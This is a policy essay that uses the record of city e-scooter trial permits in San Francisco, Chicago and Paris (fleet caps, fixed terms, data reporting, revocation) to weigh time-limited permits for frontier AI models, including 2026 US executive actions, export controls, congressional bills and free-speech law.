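# Trial permits for frontier AI: time limits, usage caps and required data, judged by the record of city scooter permits

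## Scooter permits and the idea of copying them for AI

Since 2018 many American cities have let companies rent out electric scooters on public streets only under a trial permit. A trial permit lets a company operate for a fixed period under stated conditions, after which the authority renews, changes or ends the permit. Cities usually also capped the number of scooters, required companies to send them data about the scooters, and kept the power to revoke the permit of a company that broke its terms. They devised these rules quickly, when scooters were already on the sidewalk. In 2026 governments are arguing over how to control the release of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and they could copy the scooter permit.

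### Scooters arrive without permission

Rental scooters grew out of bicycle sharing. In older bike-share systems, customers took bicycles from fixed stations and returned them to stations, and the city had normally chosen the operator through competitive bidding and bound it by contract. Companies that used no stations began operating on North American streets in January 2017, according to *Guidelines for the Regulation and Management of Shared Active Transportation* (2018), from the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO). Their customers found a bicycle or scooter with a phone app and left it wherever the trip ended, which the industry called dockless rental. Many of these companies launched without a contract, permit or business license, often without the city's knowledge. A scooter ride typically cost one dollar plus 15 cents a minute, according to Riggs, Kawashima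 and Batstone's *Exploring best practice for municipal e-scooter policy in the United States*. Customers took 38.5 million trips on shared scooters in the United States in 2018, according to NACTO's *Guidelines for Regulating Shared Micromobility* (2019).

Santa Monica, California, tried ordinary law enforcement against Bird Rides, a scooter start-up. The company was putting scooters on the city's sidewalks every day without a business license and continued despite repeated warnings and citations, according to the City of Santa Monica's *City Attorney Files Criminal Complaint Against Illegal Business Operations by Bird Rides* (2017). City prosecutors filed criminal charges on December 6, 2017, though deputy city attorney Eda Suh acknowledged that prosecution was not the usual first remedy in a regulatory case. In February 2018, Bird agreed to plead no contest and pay more than $300,000 in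 fines and restitution, according to the city's *Bird Rides, Inc. Agrees to Plead “No Contest” in Violating City Law* (2018).

Six weeks later, at the end of March 2018, Bird and two competitors, Lime and Spin, set out hundreds of scooters in San Francisco. The city was better prepared than most, because it had finished a permit application for dockless bicycles in June 2017 (National League of Cities, *In San Francisco, Keeping Micromobility at Bay*, 2019). It was also working on a scooter permit. In *San Francisco has no interest in banning electric scooters* (2018), the city attorney, Dennis Herrera, accused the three companies of rushing to get their scooters out before the permit was ready. He had sent each of them a cease-and-desist letter on April 16, calling their business practices unlawful and a public nuisance (Fortune, *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps Is About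 Motorized Scooters*, 2018).

A new law got all three companies to take their scooters away, which the letters had failed to do. On April 24 the city's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to require a permit from the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) for any company parking shared scooters on sidewalks or other public spaces, starting June 4. SFMTA (2018) counted nearly 1,900 calls to the city's service line about blocked sidewalks and dangerous riding between April 11 and May 23, and city crews impounded more than 500 scooters. Any company still operating without a permit after June 4 faced impoundment of its scooters, a fine of $100 per scooter per day and refusal of a permit, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018).

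On May 24, before the deadline for removal, the city had published the application form for a 12-month pilot. Twelve companies applied. The agency could have issued five permits but issued only two, to Scoot and Skip, with service to start by October 15. For about four months, nobody could lawfully rent out scooters from San Francisco's sidewalks. Bird, Lime and Spin were refused permits, and Lime complained to KQED, the local public broadcaster, of "a flawed permitting process". The agency said it had picked the strongest applications, but it had also weighed each applicant's record of obeying city rules.

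### The working parts of the permit

The permits that Scoot and Skip received had four parts that did most of the work, and other cities used the same ones.

The permits ran for 12 months. In *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program* (2018), the agency's director, Ed Reiskin, ordered his staff to evaluate the two companies, with a public hearing, before the sixth month and the whole pilot before the eleventh, so that recommendations would be ready when the permits ran out. NACTO advised cities to set terms of six to 12 months and to make every company reapply for each renewal.

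The permits also capped the number of scooters. Scoot and Skip could each have 625 for the first six months, after which the agency could raise the total from 1,250 to 2,500. The cap covered every scooter on public property, including those with flat batteries, so a company could not keep extra scooters in reserve on the sidewalk. The city believed that about 2,500 scooters had been on the streets at the peak of the unpermitted period, so the pilot began at about half that level. Reiskin wanted enough scooters to reach neighborhoods outside downtown and to produce results that the evaluation could measure. Several applicants had also told the agency that if five companies won permits, each would have only 250 scooters, too few to attract riders.

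SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Permit Terms and Conditions* (2018) required both companies to give the agency the real-time location of every scooter, a record of each trip's start, end, duration and distance, and the full GPS trail. The companies also submitted monthly maintenance records and monthly reports of customer calls and emails, and ran two rider surveys with questions that the agency wrote. Los Angeles had meanwhile begun a shared format for such data, the Mobility Data Specification.

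Finally, the agency could end a permit if the company broke any term or had misrepresented anything in its application. It could also suspend or revoke a permit if it judged that customers' illegal riding or parking had become a threat to public safety, which gave the company a reason to police its own customers. NACTO's 2019 guidelines added milder steps that some cities had found useful, such as a suspension of 48 to 72 hours or a cut in fleet size in place of a fine.

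How far cities agreed on these rules depends on the measure. NACTO listed fixed terms, a right to limit the number of companies, data standards and revocation among the matters that all cities should handle alike, and by 2019 it reported that most cities were using short pilots and time-limited permits for dockless vehicles. Riggs and colleagues found 183 cities with some kind of policy on scooters or similar vehicles and classified 61 of them. Fleet caps were common in that sample, but 28 of the 61 had made rules without running a pilot. Even the industry came to accept many of the rules. In *How Cities Should Regulate Scooters*, Adam Kovacevich, then Lime's head of government relations for the Americas, recommended two to four operators per city and a cap that grows with ridership, but opposed requiring real-time data.

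The reasoning behind the permit is simple enough. A city does not know what a new product will do on its streets, and the company selling it does not know either. A ban would teach the city nothing, while an open-ended license would leave it stuck with whatever happened. So it allows a limited amount for a limited time, watches, and then decides. Reiskin's memo lists what San Francisco wanted to find out:

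- how many collisions and injuries the scooters caused
- whether they blocked sidewalks, and how much staff time that took
- which neighborhoods and groups went unserved
- whether people rode them in place of driving
- what effects nobody had foreseen

Chicago took the logic furthest by using a nonrenewable "emerging business permit" that could last at most two years. When it expired, the city would have to create a permanent scooter license or have no scooters. After a first season in 2019, the responsible commissioner added a second because the city still needed evidence on whether to create that license. The commissioner set out in advance the questions the second season should settle, such as whether scooters meaningfully reduced car trips. NACTO had warned in 2018 that a pilot is informative "only if the city is explicit about what it hopes to test and learn".

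Permits were also faster to introduce than contracts, which required a procurement, and relatively easy to revoke. They remained in use after the emergency. San Francisco still issues them for a year at a time, and the current permit allows Spin to run 3,250 devices until the end of June 2027 (SFMTA, 2026).

### The same permit for a frontier model

People expected the scooter permit to spread to other technologies almost as soon as it existed. In October 2018, Axios' *Bike and scooter rules are laying the groundwork for AVs* predicted that cities would apply their caps, permits and data rules to self-driving cars. Extending them to AI models is a bigger stretch, and the terms need to be settled first.

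The AI models discussed here are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available, so a model at the frontier this year may not be there next year. Deployment means making a model available for use by the public, by selected customers or within the developer's own company. It takes four main forms.

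- **An app.** People type or speak to the model through a website or a phone.
- **A programming interface, or API.** Other companies' software sends requests to the model and builds products on the answers. Here, as with an app, the model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can count requests, keep records of them and refuse them.
- **Downloadable weights.** Anyone can copy the numbers and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see what they do with it or take the copies back. Models released this way are called open-weight models.
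- **Internal use.** The developer's own staff and software use a model that no customer can reach.

A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball draws similar lines. It distinguishes release of the weights alone, release of the weights with code and training data, "hosted inference" through an API or user interface, and distribution on a device. These are all ways of providing a model to someone else, so the list excludes internal use. A trial permit could cover internal use too if the law defined deployment broadly enough.

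Under the proposal, a developer would need a permit from a public authority before deploying a frontier model. The permit would name the model and the form of deployment and run for a fixed term. The developer would have to stay within a usage cap, which limits how many people or organizations may use the model, how much they may use it, or for what purposes. It would also have to send the authority telemetry (data its systems automatically record about how people use the model) and incident reports (notices that a defined harmful or dangerous event has occurred). If the developer broke the terms, or the data showed serious harm, the authority could lower the cap, suspend the permit or end it. At the end of the term, the developer would have to apply again, and the authority would renew the permit, change its terms or refuse.

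A trial permit differs from a safety test before release, which is a single check made when hardly anyone has used the model. San Francisco screened scooter companies before letting them start, and an AI authority could screen developers too. But a trial permit relies heavily on evidence from real use, gathered while that use is still limited. It covers what the developer does with a model after training, not the training itself.

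### Earlier proposals

Nobody appears to have published a proposal that carries the whole scooter permit over to frontier AI. Several proposals contain pieces of it.

Calls for AI pilots are common, though they often come from people who want less regulation. A Cato Institute paper on the innovation lost to state and local AI rules recommends pilot programs and regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox lets selected firms try out a product under relaxed rules while officials observe. The Cato version would give participants some protection from liability, and the paper cites a Utah law that offers AI companies targeted relief from regulation. Like San Francisco's scooter permit, a sandbox is meant to help officials learn, but it loosens rules that already bind a firm, whereas the permit put conditions on companies that had been operating with almost none.

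Proposals for frontier models have mostly dealt with the time before release or with the developer's own safety plans. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argue that the US administration has no authority to compel vetting of frontier models, and propose a voluntary check before deployment using existing tools of two federal bodies, one for AI standards and one for cybersecurity. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold each large developer's published safety framework to minimum standards (ARI, 2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares existing frontier AI rules and names four common pillars: a written safety framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Many of the rules also require incident reports, which is close to the scooter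 permit's data requirement. The four pillars do not include an expiry date or a limit on use.

The blogger stashpop compares scooters and AI in passing in *This disruptive technology is causing outrage*. He or she writes that a scooter company that switched off its speed limiter to beat its rivals would face serious scrutiny, and that AI companies cutting corners on safety deserve the same. stashpop also calls for updated laws and institutional policies, and warns that bans rarely end demand.

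In practice, the US government has come closer to a capped trial than most of these proposals do. The Center for American Progress recounts that in 2026 OpenAI, at the government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and that the administration then cleared a broad launch in July. Scoot and Skip could read in advance what would make them lose their permits, whereas ARI describes the administration's criteria for holding back frontier models as "unspecified".

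## Who has the power to require a permit

San Francisco could require scooter companies to apply for a permit because it controls its streets and sidewalks. A dockless company keeps its scooters on public property between rides, and the city decides who may do business there. The permit law of April 2018 needed to cover only parking, not the scooter, the app or the price of a ride, because a company that could not park its scooters had no practical way to operate in the city.

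AI developers don't depend on public streets the way scooter companies do. Frontier models run in data centers, mostly on private land, and a customer in San Francisco can use one that runs in another state or country. A county can refuse to let a company build a data center, but the company can run its model elsewhere, so the refusal gives the county little control over the model. A government that wants to require permits has to find something else that developers cannot do without.

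Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* takes the word "chokepoint" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who used it for a crucial point in an economic or information network where a state can control other parties' access. In 2026 the US government could use two chokepoints without any new law: foreign access to American technology and its own purchases of AI.

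### From a voluntary order to export controls

The Trump administration began by asking AI companies to take part in a voluntary review of new models. In May 2026 it invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the president sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, then called off the ceremony about three hours before the start. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had telephoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared the voluntary review could turn into licensing. Trump signed a revised order on June 2 that cut the time for government review from 90 days to 30, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026).

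Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. According to Just Security, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and nothing limits how long they may have it before the public does. Some press reports instead described the 30 days as a review before public release.

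The drafters also added a disclaimer to the order to address the fear that Sacks raised. Under it, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a compulsory power. Since April, Anthropic had offered its strongest model, Mythos 5, only to the government and a few dozen companies because it judged the model too dangerous for the public. In June it released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with added safeguards, to everyone. Reports soon followed that users could get around the safeguards and produce cybersecurity threats. On June 12 the department imposed export controls on both models and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block every foreign national from using Fable, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign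 ones, so it switched the models off worldwide.

The shutdown lasted a little over two weeks. On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos to a limited set of vetted users. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable returned from July 1. HSF Kramer describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Earlier controls had mostly covered chips and computing hardware.

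Controlling AI at the border leaves gaps. The order applied to foreign nationals, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check nationality could probably obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. Such an order also would not stop a company's American staff from using a model internally. US export rules generally exempt software that its maker has published for anyone to download, so they are a poor tool for restricting open-weight models already on the internet.

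OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on June 26 and told officials who the partners were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

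### Whether this amounts to licensing

The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary, and the text of the order supports that claim. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the steps together gave the president the main powers of a license, even though no single step created one. In its account, his officials set the standard a model must meet and decide who gets the model early and when the public may have it. OpenAI had also seen what the government could do to a competitor two weeks before its own preview.

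The Center for American Progress's argument is persuasive about the effect on OpenAI, which held back a launch until officials agreed to it, but less so in suggesting that the administration was punishing companies for not complying. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had taken part in the voluntary process, showing the government its model before release and working with officials to reduce the risks, and the export controls came anyway.

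Under the scooter permit, Scoot and Skip accepted the city's terms and in return got written permission to operate for long enough to plan around. In the summer of 2026, an AI developer carried many of the burdens of a license but had no such permission.

Tillipman thinks the lasting pressure will come from the government's purchasing. The leading developers already sell to federal agencies and want to sell more. An agency can give a bidder a better score if its model has gone through the government's review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. She points to FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud computing. It began as guidance and became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress eventually wrote it into law. Federal contractors can pass such requirements on to their own suppliers, so a developer may have to meet them without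 signing a government contract.

Federal purchasing power is a limited substitute for a city's control of its sidewalks. A company with no direct or indirect federal customers can ignore it. Outsiders would also find its use hard to follow or challenge, because the threshold for a covered model is classified and the order gives developers no right they can enforce in court.

A civilian office in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), offered a more open channel. It has tested models since 2024 under publicly announced agreements with developers, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its results while they put the order into effect. Tillipman would make CAISI responsible for the public standard and have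 the NSA supply the secret threat information in an annex.

### The SI Force and its deadlines

The administration has since added dated promises from six companies. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord with four commitments and no dates. They agreed to deadlines after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs. The White House published the deadlines on December 3, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

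By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- hire an external auditor
- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls

By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary and, as Stan points out, set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on December 31. None of the listed commitments makes a release depend on what an auditor finds. The accord also covers only the six companies that signed it, which do not include Microsoft, another developer of frontier models. San Francisco's law, by contrast, applied to every company that wanted to leave scooters on the city's sidewalks.

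### Three bills in Congress

Congress could impose such a rule on AI developers. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce among the states and with foreign nations, and selling a model over the internet to customers across the country is plainly commerce. The original version of *The Frontier Act*, a current proposal in the U.S. House of Representatives, relied on that power in its opening lines, which would provide for federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". The commerce power is the closest American counterpart to a city's control of its streets, and it is broader than export controls or purchasing.

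By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, but none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has a revised FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) sets out the main differences.

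| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who examines the model** | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **What a developer needs before release** | Government approval | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Testing, and compliance with federal safety standards |
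| **Power to block** | The government can withhold approval | The government can block a dangerous model | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

Only the MONITOR Act works like San Francisco's permit, because a developer may not start without permission. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime and say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The choice matters most when the regulator is slow or short of staff, since delay holds back a launch under MONITOR, while under FRONTIER the launch goes ahead unless officials act to stop it.

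Schiff had leaned toward close supervision for some months. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" within AI companies and wanted a law requiring every AI company to have them.

The FRONTIER Act would have the government license the inspectors, called verification organizations. In the July version, an under secretary of commerce licenses and oversees them, according to the *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. That version required a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order against a model, a much higher bar than a city had to meet to suspend a scooter permit. It also set civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and let state attorneys general who opted in enforce them alongside the U.S. attorney general.

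Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its tests would apply before a company uses a model internally as well as before it sells one. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also require companies to meet "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is closer to a speed limit on development than to a cap on users. When the sponsors published their outline in November, Jacobs described a narrower power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", along with civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

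The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act would start almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. San Francisco went from a vote to a working scooter permit requirement in under six weeks. Hashim and colleagues describe no expiry date for an approval and no cap on a model's use in any of the three bills. Even MONITOR would therefore create only the first part of a trial permit, the duty to ask for approval. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed.

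### Why a permit needs a statute

A president could not require developers to hold permits by order alone. The June order cites no statute for its review of models, and Just Security argues that a mandatory version would need the backing of an existing or new law. Without that, the courts would quickly stop it. The best-known precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

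Extending an old law to cover AI would also be risky. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political significance. A general licensing system for frontier models would very likely raise such a question.

Export controls rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is one reason the administration could move so fast in June. The Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action. Whether the Act covers the June 12 order is unsettled. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access, according to HSF Kramer.

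The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to grant that power openly and for a limited time, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

A state might act before Congress does. States have general authority to protect public safety and, unlike Congress, do not need to base each law on a power listed in the Constitution. They can also regulate the sale of goods from other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers raised most of the affected pigs in other states. The same reasoning could support a state permit for models sold to its residents, unless Congress passed a law overriding the permit. But a developer might find it easier to stop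 selling in a small state than to comply.

### Whether licensing a model restrains speech

AI developers can argue that a model is speech, an argument scooter companies could not make about their rentals. If courts agreed, a permit would fall under the much stricter law on prior restraints, which are rules that block speech or publication in advance, often by requiring permission. American courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional, because a censor can silence a speaker before any judge has reviewed the matter.

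Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. The closest precedent, *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), also concerned export controls. A federal appeals panel held that licensing the export of encryption source code was a prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the case ended without a final ruling on the point. Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did.

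The reasoning in *Corley* supports a permit that deals with hacking or weapons, because the authority would be judging what a model can do, much as a city judges whether a scooter's brakes work. Developers also have a weaker free-speech claim for model weights than for source code, since programmers write and read code to exchange ideas and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Their claim looks stronger for a model's answers, which are in ordinary language, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. A permit that depended on a model's political opinions would be much harder to defend than one that depended on its ability to hack a power company.

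If courts do treat releasing a model as speech, whether they uphold a permit requirement will depend on its details. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a Lakewood, Ohio, rule that required annual permits for newspaper boxes on city sidewalks and left the mayor almost free to refuse them. The Court reasoned that an official with that much discretion could favor friendly newspapers without admitting it. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld permits for large events in Chicago's parks. The rules there did not depend on what people meant to say, listed the grounds for refusal, set a deadline for decisions and allowed an appeal to the courts.

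The administration's handling of frontier models in 2026 looks much more like Lakewood's rule than Chicago's, because the administration's threshold is classified, its framework is unpublished and it has promised no right to a hearing. A statute could supply the missing protections by naming the dangerous abilities that justify refusal, giving the regulator a fixed time to decide and sending disputes quickly to a judge. The MONITOR Act would need those protections most, since it requires approval for every covered release.

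The Court in *Lakewood* was also troubled that newspapers had to renew their permits every year, because a publisher that knows the mayor will soon decide on its next permit may soften what it prints in the meantime. A trial permit for AI would put developers in the same position whenever their permits came up for renewal.

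## Time limits, selection and renewal

San Francisco has issued time-limited scooter permits for long enough to show what happens when they expire. The city held four competitions for them between 2018 and 2024, and in 2026 it extended two permits without holding a fifth competition.

### Choosing the companies

In the first competition, SFMTA staff gave 12 applications letter grades, based mostly on what the companies promised to do, such as training riders and keeping sidewalks clear. The two winners, Scoot and Skip, did not get the best grades in every category. For example, Spin and HOPR earned the top grade for their plans to keep parked scooters out of the way, while Scoot got a lower one. Reiskin also found that none of the 12 had proposed adequate community outreach, so he made the two winners write new plans.

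Lime, Spin and Jump (Uber's scooter and bicycle company) appealed. Lime's lawyers, Morrison & Foerster, argued that the agency was biased and had not told applicants its evaluation criteria before the deadline. Lime also went to court in October 2018 to stop the launch. According to KQED, it supported its claim of bias by quoting Art Torres, a member of the agency's board, who had spoken of "bad actors" and said the city should not reward companies that defied cease-and-desist orders.

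Judge Harold Kahn refused to block the launch, and Scoot and Skip started on schedule. Lime still called the hearing a victory in a statement to Gizmodo (*San Francisco's Electric Scooter Drama Is Getting Feisty*). Lime said the judge had voiced serious concerns about the selection and ordered five agency officials and staff, including Reiskin, to testify.

The city had also rejected all three administrative appeals by mid-February 2019, according to SFBay (2019). Mission Local (2019) reported that the hearing officer who ruled against Spin still urged the agency to "seriously consider" letting it compete again soon.

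Spin did not have to wait long, because the agency opened a second competition that summer. It published its full scoring sheet with the application form, which addressed one of Lime's complaints. According to *2019-2020 Powered Scooter Share Permit Program* (Maguire, 2019), staff scored each answer from 1 to 4 and averaged the scores within each of eight sections. Plans for safe riding and parking counted for 20 percent of the total, as did experience, while the safety of the scooter itself counted for only 5 percent. An average below 2 in any section disqualified the company, whatever its total.

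Eleven companies applied and four won 12-month permits: Scoot (79.3 out of 100), Spin (78.0), Jump (77.6) and Lime (76.3). Lyft met every minimum but lost with 71.1. Skip had been running scooters in the city for almost a year, but it scored 1.0 for device safety, which disqualified it. Its total of 60.6 was also too low to win a permit.

The agency had planned to mark down companies with many citations in its scoring, but dropped the idea after learning that many other cities issued none. It also ignored its own citations, so part of what it had learned about Scoot and Skip during the pilot did not count. Staff also found formula errors in their spreadsheet and reissued the results three days later, with the same four winners.

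Bird returned by buying Scoot in 2019, and the agency listed Bird's experience in more than 120 markets among the strengths of Scoot's application. All three companies that launched without permits in March 2018 were therefore back by the end of 2019, directly or through a subsidiary.

### What the evaluations changed

SFMTA published its *Powered Scooter Share Mid-Pilot Evaluation* in April 2019, six months into the first permits. It covered fleet size, injuries, complaints, who was riding and how they would otherwise have traveled. Complaints about parking and sidewalk riding had fallen sharply since spring 2018, when scooters operated without permits. A rider survey suggested that up to 40 percent of trips might be replacing car trips, but few low-income residents had signed up for discounts.

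Evidence on injuries was limited because police and hospital records generally did not show whether a scooter was rented or private. The agency could tie only the companies' own reports to the pilot, and those listed 34 collisions between October and February.

The agency planned a full evaluation for the fall to recommend whether to allow rental scooters permanently. Its board made the program permanent before then, on July 16, 2019, based on mid-pilot findings that covered about five months of the 12-month pilot. The first permits were due to expire on October 14, and staff needed the summer to collect and score applications to avoid a gap in service.

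The pilot had a clearer effect on the terms of the next permits. By the end of it, Scoot and Skip had fitted all their scooters with locks that attach to bike racks, which ended most parking problems, according to SFMTA's *Moving Down the Path With E Scooters*. The 2019 permits required the locks. Both companies had also struggled to keep enough scooters on the street, so the new permits required each company to deploy at least half its allowed fleet.

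The agency hired the consultants Fehr & Peers for its next big review, the *Powered Scooter Evaluation Report* (2023). They analyzed 1.7 million rides from 2022, surveyed 582 riders and interviewed officials in six other cities. A third of the riders would otherwise have walked, 24 percent would have taken public transportation, and about another third would have gone by car, mostly with Uber or Lyft. Scooters replaced some driving, as Reiskin had hoped in 2018, but they more often replaced walking or public transportation.

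*Powered Scooter Share Permit Program Evaluation* (Toran, 2023) summarized for the board the consultants' advice to keep the city's permit system, consider two-year permits and add a third company, since riders had complained about prices. The agency adopted two-year permits in 2024 but could not add a third company because nobody else applied.

### Permits that outlast their terms

The permits' official terms grew longer, and from 2019 every group of permits outlasted its original term. The history in Tumlin (2024), in *FY25-FY26 Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*, and the agency's 2026 papers give these figures:

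| Competition | Permits issued | Original term | Total time, with extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2019 | 4 | 12 months | about 20 months |
| 2021 | 3 | 12 months, with an option for 12 more | 36 months |
| 2024 | 2 | 24 months | 36 months, and possibly 48 |

The 2019 permits were extended because of the pandemic. The board approved the third year of the 2021 permits in April 2023, five months before the consultants finished their report.

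In the latest case, SFMTA's *Resolution No. 260505-036* (2026) suspends the two-year limit on permits and lets the director extend those of Lime and Spin to June 30, 2028. It notes that both companies are in good standing and gives "more efficient use of limited staff resources" as a reason for the extension. It does not mention an evaluation. The board passed it 6–0 on May 5, in a single vote with other items the board considered simple or routine, including new parking meters. Nobody from the public commented (SFMTA's *Meeting Minutes* (2026)).

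The director has used only half of that power so far. In June the agency extended both permits by one year, to June 30, 2027. SFMTA's *FY2025-2026 Powered Scooter Share Program Permit (Extended)* (2026) shows the extension for Lime, and a matching SFMTA letter shows it for Spin. The 2028 date is the latest the resolution allows.

In KQED's *SF's E-Scooter Complaints Have More Than Doubled* (2026), Kate Toran, the official who runs the program, said it was now mature and that her staff wanted to work on newer devices such as electric motorcycles. Complaints had more than doubled in 2025, although Toran thought changes to the reporting system might explain part of the rise. Aaron Peskin, a former city supervisor, wanted the companies kept "on a short leash". A new competition would have been the natural time to consider whether the complaints called for different terms.

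### Paris lets its contracts end

Paris also chose its operators by competition, but voters ended the service. By 2019 about a dozen companies had put some 20,000 scooters on the city's streets. The city held a tender and in July 2020 chose Lime, Dott and Tier, allowing each 5,000 scooters. It also made riders park in marked bays and had the companies slow their scooters automatically in crowded areas.

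Complaints continued, and Mayor Anne Hidalgo called a referendum for April 2, 2023. About 103,000 people voted, roughly 7.5 percent of those registered, and 89 percent of the votes were against rental scooters. The operators blamed the low turnout on the small number of polling places and the lack of online voting, which they said had kept younger riders away. The vote was not legally binding, but Hidalgo had promised to follow it.

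The rentals stopped at the end of August, when the contracts ran out. The three companies sent their scooters to other cities and kept renting out bicycles in Paris. Parisians could still ride scooters they owned.

The time limit made the ban easy to carry out, because Paris only had to let the companies' contracts expire. To cancel them early, the city would probably have had to show that the companies had broken the terms, or pay compensation. But a time limit does not ensure that the decision at the end rests on evidence. Fewer than 7 percent of registered voters voted for the ban, and the ballot question was only whether people were for or against rental scooters.

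### Fewer companies to choose from

San Francisco had 12 applicants for scooter permits in 2018, 11 in 2019 and two in 2024. The industry had shrunk by then. Lime took over Jump in 2020. Bird pulled out of San Francisco in February 2023, bought Spin that September and filed for bankruptcy in December. Dott and Tier merged in 2024.

The 2024 competition therefore involved little selection. Spin scored 77.13 and Lime 73.10, and both met the minimum standards and won. The city's overall limit left room for thousands more scooters, but demand was weak. Each scooter averaged about one trip a day in April 2024, down from 2.3 just before the pandemic, according to Tumlin. Seattle has even less choice, with Lime as its only provider through 2026, according to *Alki Community Council Meeting May 2026* (2026), a presentation by the city's transportation department (SDOT).

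Selection rules probably played a small part in this. Experience made up a fifth of each applicant's score in San Francisco in 2019, which favored companies already operating in many cities. The agency also stopped at four permits, partly because each extra company meant more work for staff. But most of the missing companies had failed, merged or lost interest.

Whatever the cause, the agency's threat not to renew a permit is now weaker. Lime averaged about 2,600 scooters in service in 2025 and Spin about 2,100, so losing Lime would remove more than half the city's rental scooters unless Spin expanded. The agency also relies on the two companies. In 2026, it asked them to put out extra scooters for major events because public transportation might not meet demand.

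### Choosing a term for AI

A 12-month permit would be too long for most frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. If GPT-5 had gone through a pilot like San Francisco's, the six-month evaluation would have appeared in February 2026, after two newer models were released. The permit would still have been in force when OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 in June.

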